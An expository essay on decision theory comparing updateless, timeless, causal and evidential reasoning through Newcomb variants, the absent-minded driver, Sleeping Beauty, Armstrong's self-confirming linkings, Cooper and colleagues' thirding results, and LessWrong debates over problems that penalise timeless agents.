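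Every step of that proof is valid, so a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of correct mathematical arguments. The failure can also happen by accident. If getting the $10 involves a long computation, the proof of that payoff gets longer, but the misleading proof stays short because it can ignore the computation. An agent that checks shorter proofs first may then find the misleading one first.

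Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when this happens to one kind of agent. For each action, the agent tests possible payoffs in a fixed order until it finds one it can prove, and it knows the order. With two actions, and leaving ties aside, it takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff it tests for the better action is lower than both of these:

- the payoff that the worse action really has
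- the first payoff it tests for the worse action

We can apply this to Newcomb's problem with an exact simulation. Suppose the agent first tests whether one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000. Since $1,000 is more than nothing, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Benson-Tilsen proved that testing the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action. This has much the same effect as Slepnev's step 1. Benson-Tilsen finds the strategy unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent that could edit its code would keep it.

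Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. An agent that uses them estimates how good the world is likely to be given that its algorithm follows a certain policy. But if it can work out that it won't follow that policy, it is conditioning on something with probability zero, and the answer is undefined. Dai's mathematical intuition therefore has to be accurate about mathematics and also leave the agent unsure about its own choice.

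### Beliefs that make themselves true

All these methods assume there is already a fact about how closely other agents match this one. But when agents reason about each other, how closely they match may depend on what they believe about the match. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines a linking as a restriction on which combinations of choices two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

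In the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's amounts, two players who reason alike might hold any of these beliefs:

| What both players believe | How each compares the options | What both do | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **We will choose alike** | $1,000,000 for declining, $1,000 for taking | Decline | Yes |
| **We will choose differently** | $0 for declining, $1,001,000 for taking | Take | No |
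| **The other will choose as if our choices were independent** | Taking is $1,000 better either way | Take | Yes |

The last belief is roughly how Armstrong describes CDT. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where each player gets $1,000,000 and one where each gets $1,000. We could know a great deal about how the players' minds work and still be unable to predict whether they will cooperate, because that depends on which belief they have adopted.

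Armstrong's theory, which he presents as a version of UDT, tells an agent to adopt a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. He recommends this for its practical gains, without claiming it is the ideal theory of rational choice. As with superrationality, both sides must take part to get the gains. In the ten-person example, the other nine have already chosen, so the agent can't make them similar by deciding to regard them as similar. Believing that they are similar helps only if enough of them believed it too.

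Agents can also be linked for some choices and not for others. In one of Armstrong's examples, a fair coin determines whether one agent exists (heads) or two (tails). Each agent can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and any profit goes to a cause they share. If every agent buys at price *x*, the expected profit is:

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

Buying is therefore worthwhile below about £0.67. If each agent also has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon enough to value it at 5p extra, the belief that they will choose alike is self-confirming only when the price is below £0.67 or above about £0.72. Between those prices the belief can be false, because an agent that likes the coupon may buy it while the other refuses. Armstrong says that neither buys if they give up the belief, in which case their choices are sure to match.

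Armstrong doesn't say how agents who differ should divide the gains from cooperating. Exact copies can't expect to profit at each other's expense, but agents with different aims may each prefer a different linking, and so have something to negotiate. He also leaves aside linkings that are probable but not certain, and most real similarities are of that kind.

### Whose welfare a policy serves

Even if UDT could determine which agents' choices are linked, it would still need a rule for whose payoffs to count. In 2018 a critic on LessWrong argued that, for lack of such a rule, UDT gives no answer when an agent's choice affects how many others end up in its position.

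The critic's main example is a variant of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller. The driver can tell whether the traveller will pay, and normally leaves behind anyone who won't, but 1% of the time gives them the lift anyway. Should a traveller who has reached the town pay?

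| Policy | Share who reach town | Average payoff of those who reach town | Average payoff of all travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 100% | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| **Refuse** | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

If the policy should benefit everyone who might observe what the traveller now observes, only those who reach the town count, and refusing to pay is better. If it should benefit all travellers, paying is better. UDT is usually taken to recommend paying, but its formula is compatible with either way of counting.

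Copies raise the same problem. Suppose a genie offers someone $10 or $1,000,001. If it predicts she will choose the larger sum, it creates 999,999 clones who face what looks like the same offer but receive only $1 each. The average payoff from choosing the larger sum is $2, so an agent that maximises the average takes the $10.

A natural repair is to fix the group in advance by counting everyone who would be in the agent's position under at least one of the options. But then an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others is better. In another of the critic's examples, option A has an average payoff of 3 and option B an average of 4, so B is better. The critic then adds a disastrous third option, which would put one more person in the agent's position. Counting that person changes the averages to 2 for A and about −333 for B, so A becomes better.

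A defender of UDT replied that the policy should serve all the travellers, and that anyone who expected to meet the driver and could rewrite their own code would make themselves into someone who pays. He thought the disastrous option would not matter if the people involved were clones who all existed anyway. He was less sure about what the critic called semi-clones, who make the same choice in this kind of problem but have different lives and preferences. A group forecast is likely to include semi-clones, and the critic pointed out that a selfish agent has much less reason to care about them.

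The defender then proposed that a policy should link the decisions of two agents if their goals never conflict, or if they descend from a single earlier agent, as clones do. The critic objected that an agent can seldom be certain about its past. If there is any chance that it came into existence a moment ago with false memories, it may not share an ancestor with the agents it seems to resemble. The defender accepted that his rule applies only when the ancestry is certain, so it does not cover agents who are 99% likely to share an ancestor. He said that every theory has limits, and that when there is more than one reference class, "you need game theory, not decision theory". The critic replied that he had never seen anyone state this limit before.

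In a related discussion, a defender of UDT illustrated such a limit with an example. Ten selfish people go to sleep, and an experimenter wakes one of them at random. If she presses button 1, she gets a mild electric shock and the experiment ends. If she presses button 2, she gets a chocolate bar, and the experimenter wakes the other nine and offers them the same buttons. For them, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. If a shock counts as −1 and the chocolate as +1, then before the experiment a policy of pressing button 1 is worth −0.1 to each person, and a policy of pressing button 2 is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. UDT therefore recommends button 1.

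But if everyone else will press button 1, anyone who wakes up knows that she was the first, and she would do better to press button 2. The UDT policy is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The policy works only if the ten decide together, and UDT can't make selfish strangers do that.

The defender's rule would also exclude most group forecasts. The nine people in the ten-person example want money for themselves and share no earlier self with the agent, so the rule would treat them as other players in a game. Dai's original approach applies to them, but it depends on the missing mathematical intuition.

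### Dai's open problems in 2023

By 2023 Dai was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. He published a list of problems that it had revealed or left unsolved, several of which concern copies and selfishness. (One, about populations that mix UDT agents with causal ones, is a matter of who profits from similarity.)

The first item on his list was self-regarding values, which UDT's utility function can't express. Suppose someone will copy you and then ask one copy to pay $10 so that the other receives $1,000,000. Before the copying, you would want that copy to pay, but afterwards it will refuse if it cares only about itself. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming that agents don't have such values, but people apparently do.

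It isn't even clear what a selfish agent wants. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness, which lead to different prices for his coupon. Suppose two agents exist if the coin lands tails, but only one of them, chosen at random, exists if it lands heads. An agent that cares only about its own body ignores the case where the coin lands heads and the other agent exists. Buying at price *x* is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x* to it, so it pays up to about £0.67. An agent that identifies with whoever has its psychology also counts the loss in that case. Buying is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* to this agent, so it pays only up to £0.50.

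One researcher replied to Dai that it is always sensible to commit to caring about one's copies, and that people who don't are being irrational, much like people who procrastinate. Another proposal was that every copy should serve the original's interests, which works only if it is clear which one is the original.

Dai also pointed out that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and inputs. People can't, so he asked how they could work out which other choices are correlated with theirs. Someone answered that people do this all the time, as when they say that democracy would collapse if nobody voted, and that knowing something about where other people come from is enough to judge how alike they are. This reply shows that people make such judgements but gives no way to check them. Whether the conscientious voter in Neal's example should vote depends on whose decisions are correlated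 with hers, and she can't find that out by asking what would happen if nobody voted.

The researcher who defended caring about one's copies also outlined a different account of cooperation. Each agent starts by demanding the best result it could get, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking for. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents that lower their demands at about the same rate reach an outcome that both prefer to joint defection. If their rates are very different, they may both defect. Similarity on this account therefore means similarity in how quickly agents lower their demands. The researcher described these ideas as half-baked and corrected some of her earlier claims while explaining them. Dai thought the account plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said it also needed to explain how an agent should choose its prior.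 She considered that choice subjective, an answer Dai had already said he would find unsatisfying.

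## Whether a causal agent can one-box by believing it may be the copy

An updateless agent chooses for all its copies together, so it doesn't need to ask which of them it is. A causal agent does, because the effects of its act can depend on which copy it is. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact simulation of the agent, the agent can't rule out that it is the simulation. If it is the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the box, and one-boxing will cause the $1,000,000 to go in. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2005 that an agent could one-box for this reason without believing that the future affects the past.

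### When the simulated choice fills the box

Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose that both instances want the real agent to get as much money as possible. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing adds $1,000,000 to what the real agent receives, however many boxes the real agent later takes. If the agent is the real one, one-boxing costs $1,000. Therefore:

Gain from one-boxing = *s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000

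This gain is positive when *s* is greater than 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be either instance, the gain is $499,500. The agent is still following causal decision theory (CDT), which holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause, but it now thinks its act might affect what is in the box.

The gain is half the $999,000 that a timeless agent calculates, because a causal agent thinks it controls either the prediction or the real choice, but not both.

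The argument also requires that the simulation can't tell it is a simulation. If a sign in its room said "simulation", it would one-box, and the real agent, seeing no sign, would take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The prediction would then be wrong, so a predictor who wants to be accurate has to keep the simulation from finding out.

### Whose money the simulation wants

Now suppose each instance wants only the money it will receive itself. The simulation gets nothing either way, because the predictor shuts it down as soon as it has chosen. One-boxing therefore gains the agent nothing if it is the simulation and loses it $1,000 if it is real. A causal agent takes both boxes unless it is certain it is the simulation.

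A little concern for the real agent is enough to reverse this. If a simulated agent values a dollar for the real agent at *w* times a dollar for itself, the first term of the formula becomes *s* × *w* × $1,000,000. When *s* is one half, one-boxing is better if *w* is greater than 0.001.

An agent that wants there to be more paperclips in the real world already has this concern, because it wants the real agent to have the money whether it is the real agent or the simulation. An agent that wants pleasant experiences in its own future may not care. One reply is that "what is best for me" should include what is best for anyone with my identity, and that the simulation qualifies because it has all the agent's memories. But an agent that rejects this view of identity has made no mistake about causes or probabilities, and decision theorists usually take an agent's goals as given.

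The argument does not work for the deterministic twins, because each wants money only for itself. A twin may be unsure which of the two it is, but taking the $1,000 leaves it $1,000 better off either way.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent that doesn't know which of several places it is in has to combine its beliefs about where it is with its beliefs about what its choice affects, and it can easily count an effect twice. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver heads home from a bar at night on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

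He can't plan to exit only at the second intersection. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, then:

Expected payoff = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, which is worth 4/3.

The driver then comes to an intersection. On this plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so three fifths of his arrivals are at the first. Suppose he gives that possibility a credence of 3/5, and assumes that any new value of *p* he picks will also apply at an intersection he reaches later. The expected payoff is now:

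3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

This is highest when *p* is 1/3, so he wants to exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an intersection. The only plan he would not want to revise this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19.

A causal driver considers only what he does now, and holds his choice at the other intersection to the original plan:

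Exit now = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue now = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test.

The driver who wanted to revise his plan had counted his second choice twice. His credence of 3/5 comes from counting each arrival at an intersection separately. If he also includes his choice at the second intersection when he evaluates an arrival at the first, he counts that choice once at each intersection.

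He could avoid this, while still treating his choices as one, by leaving the probabilities of the three possible trips as they were in the bar. Every value of *p* would then have the same expected payoff as before. This suits an evidential driver but would mislead a causal one. Under the best plan, those probabilities imply a credence of 2/3 in being at the first intersection, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies two pairings: counting arrivals with causal reasoning, and keeping the original probabilities with evidential reasoning.

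Economists disagreed about which choices the driver controls. Aumann, Hart and Perry insisted that he controls only his choice at his current intersection. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein asked why he should not treat changing his mind now as evidence of what he will do when identical circumstances recur. They thought both ways of reasoning were plausible and neither was required. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem for much the same reason.

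### Predictors that are sometimes wrong

Counting arrivals is usually called thirding, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory in between. A thirder thinks Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because a third of wakings follow heads. A halfer thinks she should give it 1/2, because she already knew she would wake however the coin landed.

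Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that an imperfect predictor can create the same puzzle. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent, so there are two instances of the agent, and on heads it fills the box at random, so there is only one. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Both are far above the 0.001 threshold for one-boxing, so a causal agent one-boxes on either view.

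The choice between the thirder and halfer views matters when simulation is rare. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability *g* and otherwise fills the box at random, one-boxing is better in advance when *g* is above 0.001. A thirder gives a probability of *g*/(1 + *g*) to being the simulation, which passes 1/1,001, the threshold for one-boxing, at the same point. A halfer gives *g*/2 and doesn't one-box until *g* is about 0.002. When *g* is 0.0015, a causal halfer takes both boxes, and its expected payoff, judged in advance, is $500 lower than if it had one-boxed.

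Halving can also cost an agent money directly. In a bet adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, Beauty wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails, and gets the offer every time she wakes. A halfer always accepts. She gains $1.10 on heads but loses $2 on tails, because she wakes twice, for an average loss of 45 cents.

### From exact copies to looser links

Cooper and colleagues ask whether thirding can give a causal agent good policies in every Newcomb problem, including those without an exact copy of the agent. A "dependant" is their word for anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. A dependence function maps the probability that the agent takes each act to the probability that the dependant takes it. The agent's policy can be random, and the best policy in advance is the one with the highest expected payoff, given how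 every dependant would respond. In their terms, this standard is evidential because it applies regardless of why the dependants respond.

They have four ways of giving the agent self-locating beliefs:

| Approach | What the agent thinks it might be | Condition on the dependence function |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact model** | One of a fixed number of simulations | A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients |
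| **Successive approximations** | One of an ever larger number of simulations | Continuous, with no sudden jumps |
| **Local model** | One of some simulations whose number and use may vary with the policy it expects to follow | Differentiable, with a definite slope everywhere |
| **Generalised generalised thirding** | The dependant itself, with no simulations | Differentiable |

Their main example shows how the exact model works. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and has to choose twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability:

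*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority's act with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. She wakes twice, so she would run six simulations. With the real Dorothea, that makes seven, so thirding gives Dorothea a probability of 1/7 of being the real one and 6/7 of being a simulation. All seven want what is best for the real Dorothea.

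In a second version of the story, Theodora's behaviour follows a square-root function, which no fixed number of simulations can reproduce exactly. More simulations approximate it more closely, and with enough of them CDT permits only cooperating with certainty, which is also the best policy to choose in advance.

The local model is simpler in that its simulations need to reproduce only the slope of the dependence function at the policy the causal agent expects to follow, because the agent compares acts only given that expectation. A different expected policy may require a different set of simulations.

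### Permitting the best policy and selecting it

Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever the exact model, the local model or generalised generalised thirding applies, CDT permits every policy that is best in advance. CDT permits a policy if an agent that expects to follow it finds no act better than the ones it prescribes. The theorems say that this happens exactly when shifting the policy towards any act would initially increase the expected payoff, judged in advance, at a rate of zero or less. The best policies meet this condition, but so do policies that are only better than similar ones. Even a policy that is worse than all similar ones can meet it, because the initial rate of increase can be zero there.

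Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs two simulations of the agent and fills the opaque box only if both one-box. A thirder assigns probability 2/3 to being one of the simulations. If it expects the other simulation to one-box, then its own choice, if it is a simulation, determines whether the box is full, and one-boxing gains about $666,000 on average. If it expects the other to two-box, the box will be empty whatever it does. One-boxing then gains nothing if the agent is a simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so the agent takes both boxes. CDT permits both policies, and it gives an agent that starts out expecting to two-box no reason to switch, although one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000.

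In the first version of the twins' story, CDT permits Dorothea three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff in advance | Place among all her policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Better than any policy close to it |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Worst |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Best |

So a causal Dorothea with the recommended beliefs may follow the worst policy available to her. To rule that policy out, she would have to compare whole policies in advance, as an updateless agent does, and she would then no longer need the self-locating beliefs. Cooper and colleagues are looking for beliefs that justify a good policy to an agent that already expects to follow it, and they don't claim that these beliefs rule out bad policies. In the absent-minded driver problem, the best plan happens to be the only one that can be justified this way.

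### Thirding without simulations

The fourth approach drops the simulations. The agent gives each dependant a weight. Its credence that it is a particular dependant is proportional to that weight multiplied by the expected number of times the dependant acts. The agent also has a rule that maps each of its own acts to the dependant's behaviour. The weight and the rule together must match the slope of the dependence function.

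We can apply this to a predictor that is right 99% of the time and analyses the agent's program without running it. One acceptable choice is a weight of 1, with a rule that one-boxing makes the predictor 98 percentage points more likely to fill the box. The agent then assigns probability 1/2 to being the predictor's analysis, and one-boxing gains an expected $489,500. A weight of 2 with an effect of 49 points is also acceptable, but it raises the probability to 2/3 and lowers the expected gain to about $326,000.

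The agent one-boxes with either weight. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that every acceptable set of weights permits the same policies. But this makes the credences hard to take literally, because an agent that really wondered whether it was a line in someone's proof could not treat one half and two thirds as interchangeable probabilities.

### Exact copies that cannot randomise separately

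All these results assume that the agent and its dependants randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with a case in which an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a box chosen at random.

If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average, and CDT permits only this policy. If their choices always match, any box the agent takes will be empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But a causal agent that expects to take neither thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in each box. If it is real, it expects to gain by paying $1 for a 50% chance of $3. If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the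 real agent to take nothing. It therefore pays for a box as long as it thinks there is any chance that it is real.

Adjusting the agent's self-locating beliefs can't fix this. A deterministic program and its exact copy match in this way, so the strategy fails for some of the closest copies.

Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT can also fail when the dependence function has sudden jumps. In at least one such problem, CDT never permits the only optimal policy, provided the agent's beliefs meet two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and believe that its act makes that copy more likely to act the same way. Second, it must give no probability to being in a situation that cannot arise.

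### A program chosen at random

Self-locating beliefs and policies can even lead to opposite choices. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, a post on an online forum, Omega picks a program at random from an enormous finite set and tests it by showing it two equal numbers and seeing whether it one-boxes. If it does, Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Another program from the same set, the player, then sees its own number and the number of the program Omega tested. The player chooses between one box and two and keeps the money.

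A program that sees that the two numbers are equal should be almost sure that it is the one under test, because every tested program sees equal numbers, while the player sees them only if Omega happened to pick the player's own program. If the program wants whoever is playing to have the money, it should therefore one-box. Someone who reasons that Omega and the player are running the same program, and so using a single computation, will also one-box.

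Now consider a programmer who has to write the player. She compares program A, which one-boxes when the numbers are equal and two-boxes otherwise, with program B, which always two-boxes:

| Program Omega tests | Payoff if the player is A | Payoff if the player is B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **B** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Any other** | Same as B | Same as A |

Program B is never worse and is sometimes $1,000 better, so she should write B. The post describes her reasoning as the closest to updateless decision theory. Its author found the advice to two-box on equal numbers strange enough to weaken their confidence in that theory.

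One commenter explained the conflict by pointing out that Omega doesn't predict the player. Every program in the set has an "evil twin" that makes the opposite choice when given equal numbers, and Omega is just as likely to test the twin. Writing a one-boxer therefore doesn't make a full box more likely. Only someone who assumes that Omega picked the player's program will see a link between the two choices, and the programmer can't assume that.

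This seems right, and it means the two kinds of reasoning answer different questions. The programmer decides which program will play, but has no influence over which programs are in Omega's set. The program under test can fill the box, but almost certainly for a different player. If it wants money only for itself, it has no reason to do so. Another commenter complained that the sum at stake is absurdly small, since program B's advantage is $1,000 divided by the number of programs. This does limit the puzzle's practical interest, but the disagreement would remain if the set were small.

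A player with the beliefs that Cooper and colleagues propose would reach the same answer as the programmer. The player's policy has no effect on the chance that the box is full, so the player would believe that its choice has no effect through Omega's test. But it would reach this answer only because those beliefs are built from the effects of policies. An agent that simply counted the places where it might be would one-box.

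### Predictions that run no copy

When the predictor asks how nine other people chose, it runs no simulation that the agent could be. The agent knows that the nine have different names and pasts from its own and have already chosen. Even if five of them run the same computation as the agent, it assigns zero probability to being one of them, so a causal agent still takes both boxes.

A prediction based on a gene is even less like a copy, because a gene doesn't choose anything. Cooper and colleagues note that committing in advance doesn't help a causal agent here either, unless it could somehow commit before it was born.

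It is less clear whether an agent can believe it may be the copy when the predictor analyses the agent instead of simulating it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with any process that is certain to act as it does, reasoning that whether the agent could be a process depends only on the functional properties of that process. But a short proof that a program will one-box need not contain anything that sees two boxes or wonders what to do. The agent would also need a test for which processes qualify, and Wei Dai doubted that anyone could design a test of this kind.

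Generalised generalised thirding needs no test because it requires only a dependence function, which contains no information about what produced it. If a predictor that reads genes has the same dependence function as one that runs simulations, a causal agent with these beliefs will one-box against both. If we described the lesion in the smoking lesion problem as a dependant, the agent would give up smoking, as a simple evidential agent does.

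The agent would also have to believe things it can see are false. Cooper and colleagues consider twins in a prisoner's dilemma who can tell which one they are by looking at the colour of their shoes. If a twin gives no probability to being the other one, CDT may not permit the policy that is best in advance. They therefore allow the twin to give that some probability anyway. The probability reflects how closely the other twin's choice depends on its own, and CDT was meant to ignore dependence that isn't causal.

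## Problems in which the imitated agent earns less

In the problems so far, agents have earned more money by running the same computation as the predictor's model. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post from 2012, describes two problems in which an agent earns less by doing so. In both, Omega simulates an agent that follows timeless decision theory (TDT), whoever the player is.

### One simulation for every player

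The first problem uses the boxes and amounts from Newcomb's problem. Omega, who never lies, says that it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem before the player came in. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed and left the box empty if it two-boxed. Omega doesn't reveal which the simulated agent did.

A TDT player runs the same computation as the simulated agent, so it expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, and it one-boxes. A player that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can work this out, conclude that the box is full and take both boxes. An evidential player does the same, because once it knows what the simulated agent did, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the box.

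The table gives the probabilities of a full box as a timeless theorist would calculate them:

| Player | *p*₁ (if it one-boxes) | *p*₂ (if it two-boxes) | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timeless** | 1 | 0 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| **Causal or evidential** | 1 | 1 | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |

The gap is only $1,000, but Omega can widen it by putting more in the transparent box. With $900,000 there, the TDT player still takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000, while the others get $1,900,000.

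### Ten boxes

In the second problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in one of ten numbered boxes, and the player may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the lowest-numbered one.

The money is always in the box the TDT agent is least likely to choose, and the smallest of ten probabilities can't be more than 10%. The TDT player therefore does best by choosing at random with equal probabilities. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and the player has a 10% chance of finding it. The player can work out that the money is in box 1 but can't use this knowledge, because if it decided on box 1, the simulated agent would too, and Omega would have put the money in box 2.

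Any other player takes box 1 and gets $1,000,000, whereas the TDT player gets $100,000 on average. With a hundred boxes, the TDT player's chance of getting the $1,000,000 falls to 1%.

Randomising is the usual answer to an opponent who predicts your move, such as a thief guessing the combination of your safe, and it normally guarantees that nobody in your position could do better. Here, however, everyone else can use the tie-breaking rule to work out where the money is. One participant in the discussion suggested that Omega could not detect an exact tie if it had to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs. The post's author replied that Omega could read the agent's program and see where it used random numbers, or could treat nearly equal frequencies as tied.

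Another participant pointed out that Omega could simulate a follower of any theory in this way, and that anyone following a different theory could then do better by working out where the money was. He suspected that this ruled out a best decision theory, much as Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can list leaves some truths unproved. Others replied that this kind of problem might just be a bad way to rank theories.

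### Are the problems fair?

*Problematic Problems for TDT* contrasts both problems with an obviously unfair one, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the player follows TDT and fills it for everyone else. In the problematic problems, Omega doesn't examine the player. The reward depends on which boxes the player takes, not on how it decides or what it would do elsewhere. By that standard both problems are as fair as Newcomb's problem, and they seem to be counterexamples to the claim that TDT agents do best whenever payoffs depend only on what an agent decides.

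One reply is that the players face different problems because they have different information. A TDT player can't tell whether it is the real player or the simulated one, while a CDT player knows it is real because Omega simulated only a TDT agent. The CDT player has this information because of the theory it follows, not because it made a better decision, so the reward still depends on the player's theory, though less obviously than in the unfair problem.

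(Omega's speech needs a small repair for this to make sense. An honest Omega must tell the simulated agent the same thing, which suggests an endless series of earlier simulations. Omega can avoid this by saying that the listener either comes after a simulation or is one.)

Another participant tried to turn this reply into a definition. A problem would be fair if a player got the same payoff for a choice whether it decided in its normal way or by tossing an equally predictable coin. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition because Omega would foresee the toss, but the first problematic problem is not. A TDT player that took both boxes because of a coin toss would get $1,001,000, since the simulated agent would still have one-boxed, but a TDT player that reasoned its way to taking both would get $1,000. The participant then noticed that the definition fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where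 the other player's move may depend on whether you are trying to predict it. Nobody in the discussion found a definition that everyone accepted.

### Could the timeless agent have done better?

Another reply is to accept the problems as they stand but deny that the TDT player made a mistake. If its computation had output two-boxing, the simulated agent would also have two-boxed, and the player would have received $1,000. So the player got as much as it could, although a different agent could get more.

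An agent that earns less than another has not necessarily chosen badly. Suppose Omega offers everyone the ordinary Newcomb's problem but also gives CDT agents $1 billion for showing up. A TDT agent will earn much less than a CDT agent whatever it does, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

This reply is reasonable, but two-boxers have long said much the same about Newcomb's problem. In the "why aren't you rich" dispute, Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. The TDT player says that it never had a choice about whether to have $1,001,000. A causal theorist will disagree, because the opaque box was full and the player could have taken the other box as well. A timeless theorist makes the corresponding objection to Lewis. Each side relies on its own reading of "if" to determine what an agent could have earned, so neither can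 use those earnings to convince the other.

If Omega simulates a CDT agent in the first problem, the simulated agent two-boxes, so the opaque box is empty. Players of every kind then take both boxes and get $1,000, so CDT agents earn no less than anyone else. Two-boxers can earn more than the simulated agent only if it one-boxes, because the opaque box is otherwise empty.

### An agent with a different comment in its code

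The timeless player might also avoid this disadvantage by differing slightly from the simulated one. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT programs that are identical except for a comment in the code that gives the program's name and has no effect when it runs. Omega simulates Alice and shows the player her code. If Alice is the player, she sees that the code matches her own exactly and one-boxes. If Bob is the player, he sees a different name, infers that he isn't the simulation, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

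*Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, a follow-up by the same author, turns this into a rule that an agent should take both boxes if it can prove that it is not the simulated agent, and one box otherwise. However, each program still earns less when Omega simulates that exact program. Omega can also defeat the rule by choosing the simulated program at random from all TDT programs and keeping its code secret. No TDT player can then prove that it wasn't chosen, so they all take one box, and CDT players still earn $1,000 more.

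The author also worried that programs that tell themselves apart so readily might stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, except with exact copies. Bob's defender thought they could avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each see a player just like themselves except for the comment, so their situations are the same and they cooperate. In Omega's problem, their situations differ because Alice sees a simulation of herself, while Bob sees a simulation of someone else.

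A critic objected that Bob can't treat Alice as the same as himself in one problem and different in the other, because they either work alike or they don't. The defender answered that two agents who work alike can still choose differently when they face different problems, and the critic eventually agreed.

The answer is consistent, but it brings back the question of which computations count as the agent's own. If the program ignores comments, Alice and Bob run the same computation on the same input, and Bob one-boxes. If it takes comments into account, their inputs differ and Bob is free to choose differently from Alice. The code differs in the same way in both cases, so whether that difference separates Alice from Bob depends on what the program does with it, and therefore partly on which computations the program treats as its own.

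Bigger differences between agents don't necessarily lead to different choices either. One participant imagined a program that behaves exactly like TDT unless there is a walrus nearby, in which case it tries to train the walrus to fight crime. The two programs are not equivalent, but Omega's problem contains no walrus, so they would seem to make the same choice there. To exempt itself, an agent would have to show that its choice on this particular problem could differ from the simulated agent's.

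People always differ in some such detail. The agent in the ten-person example could use her own name as grounds for being an exception to whatever the other nine did. But if the people who reason like her did the same, they all two-boxed, and her box is probably empty. Bob's exemption works because Alice, who determines what is in the box, can't use it too.

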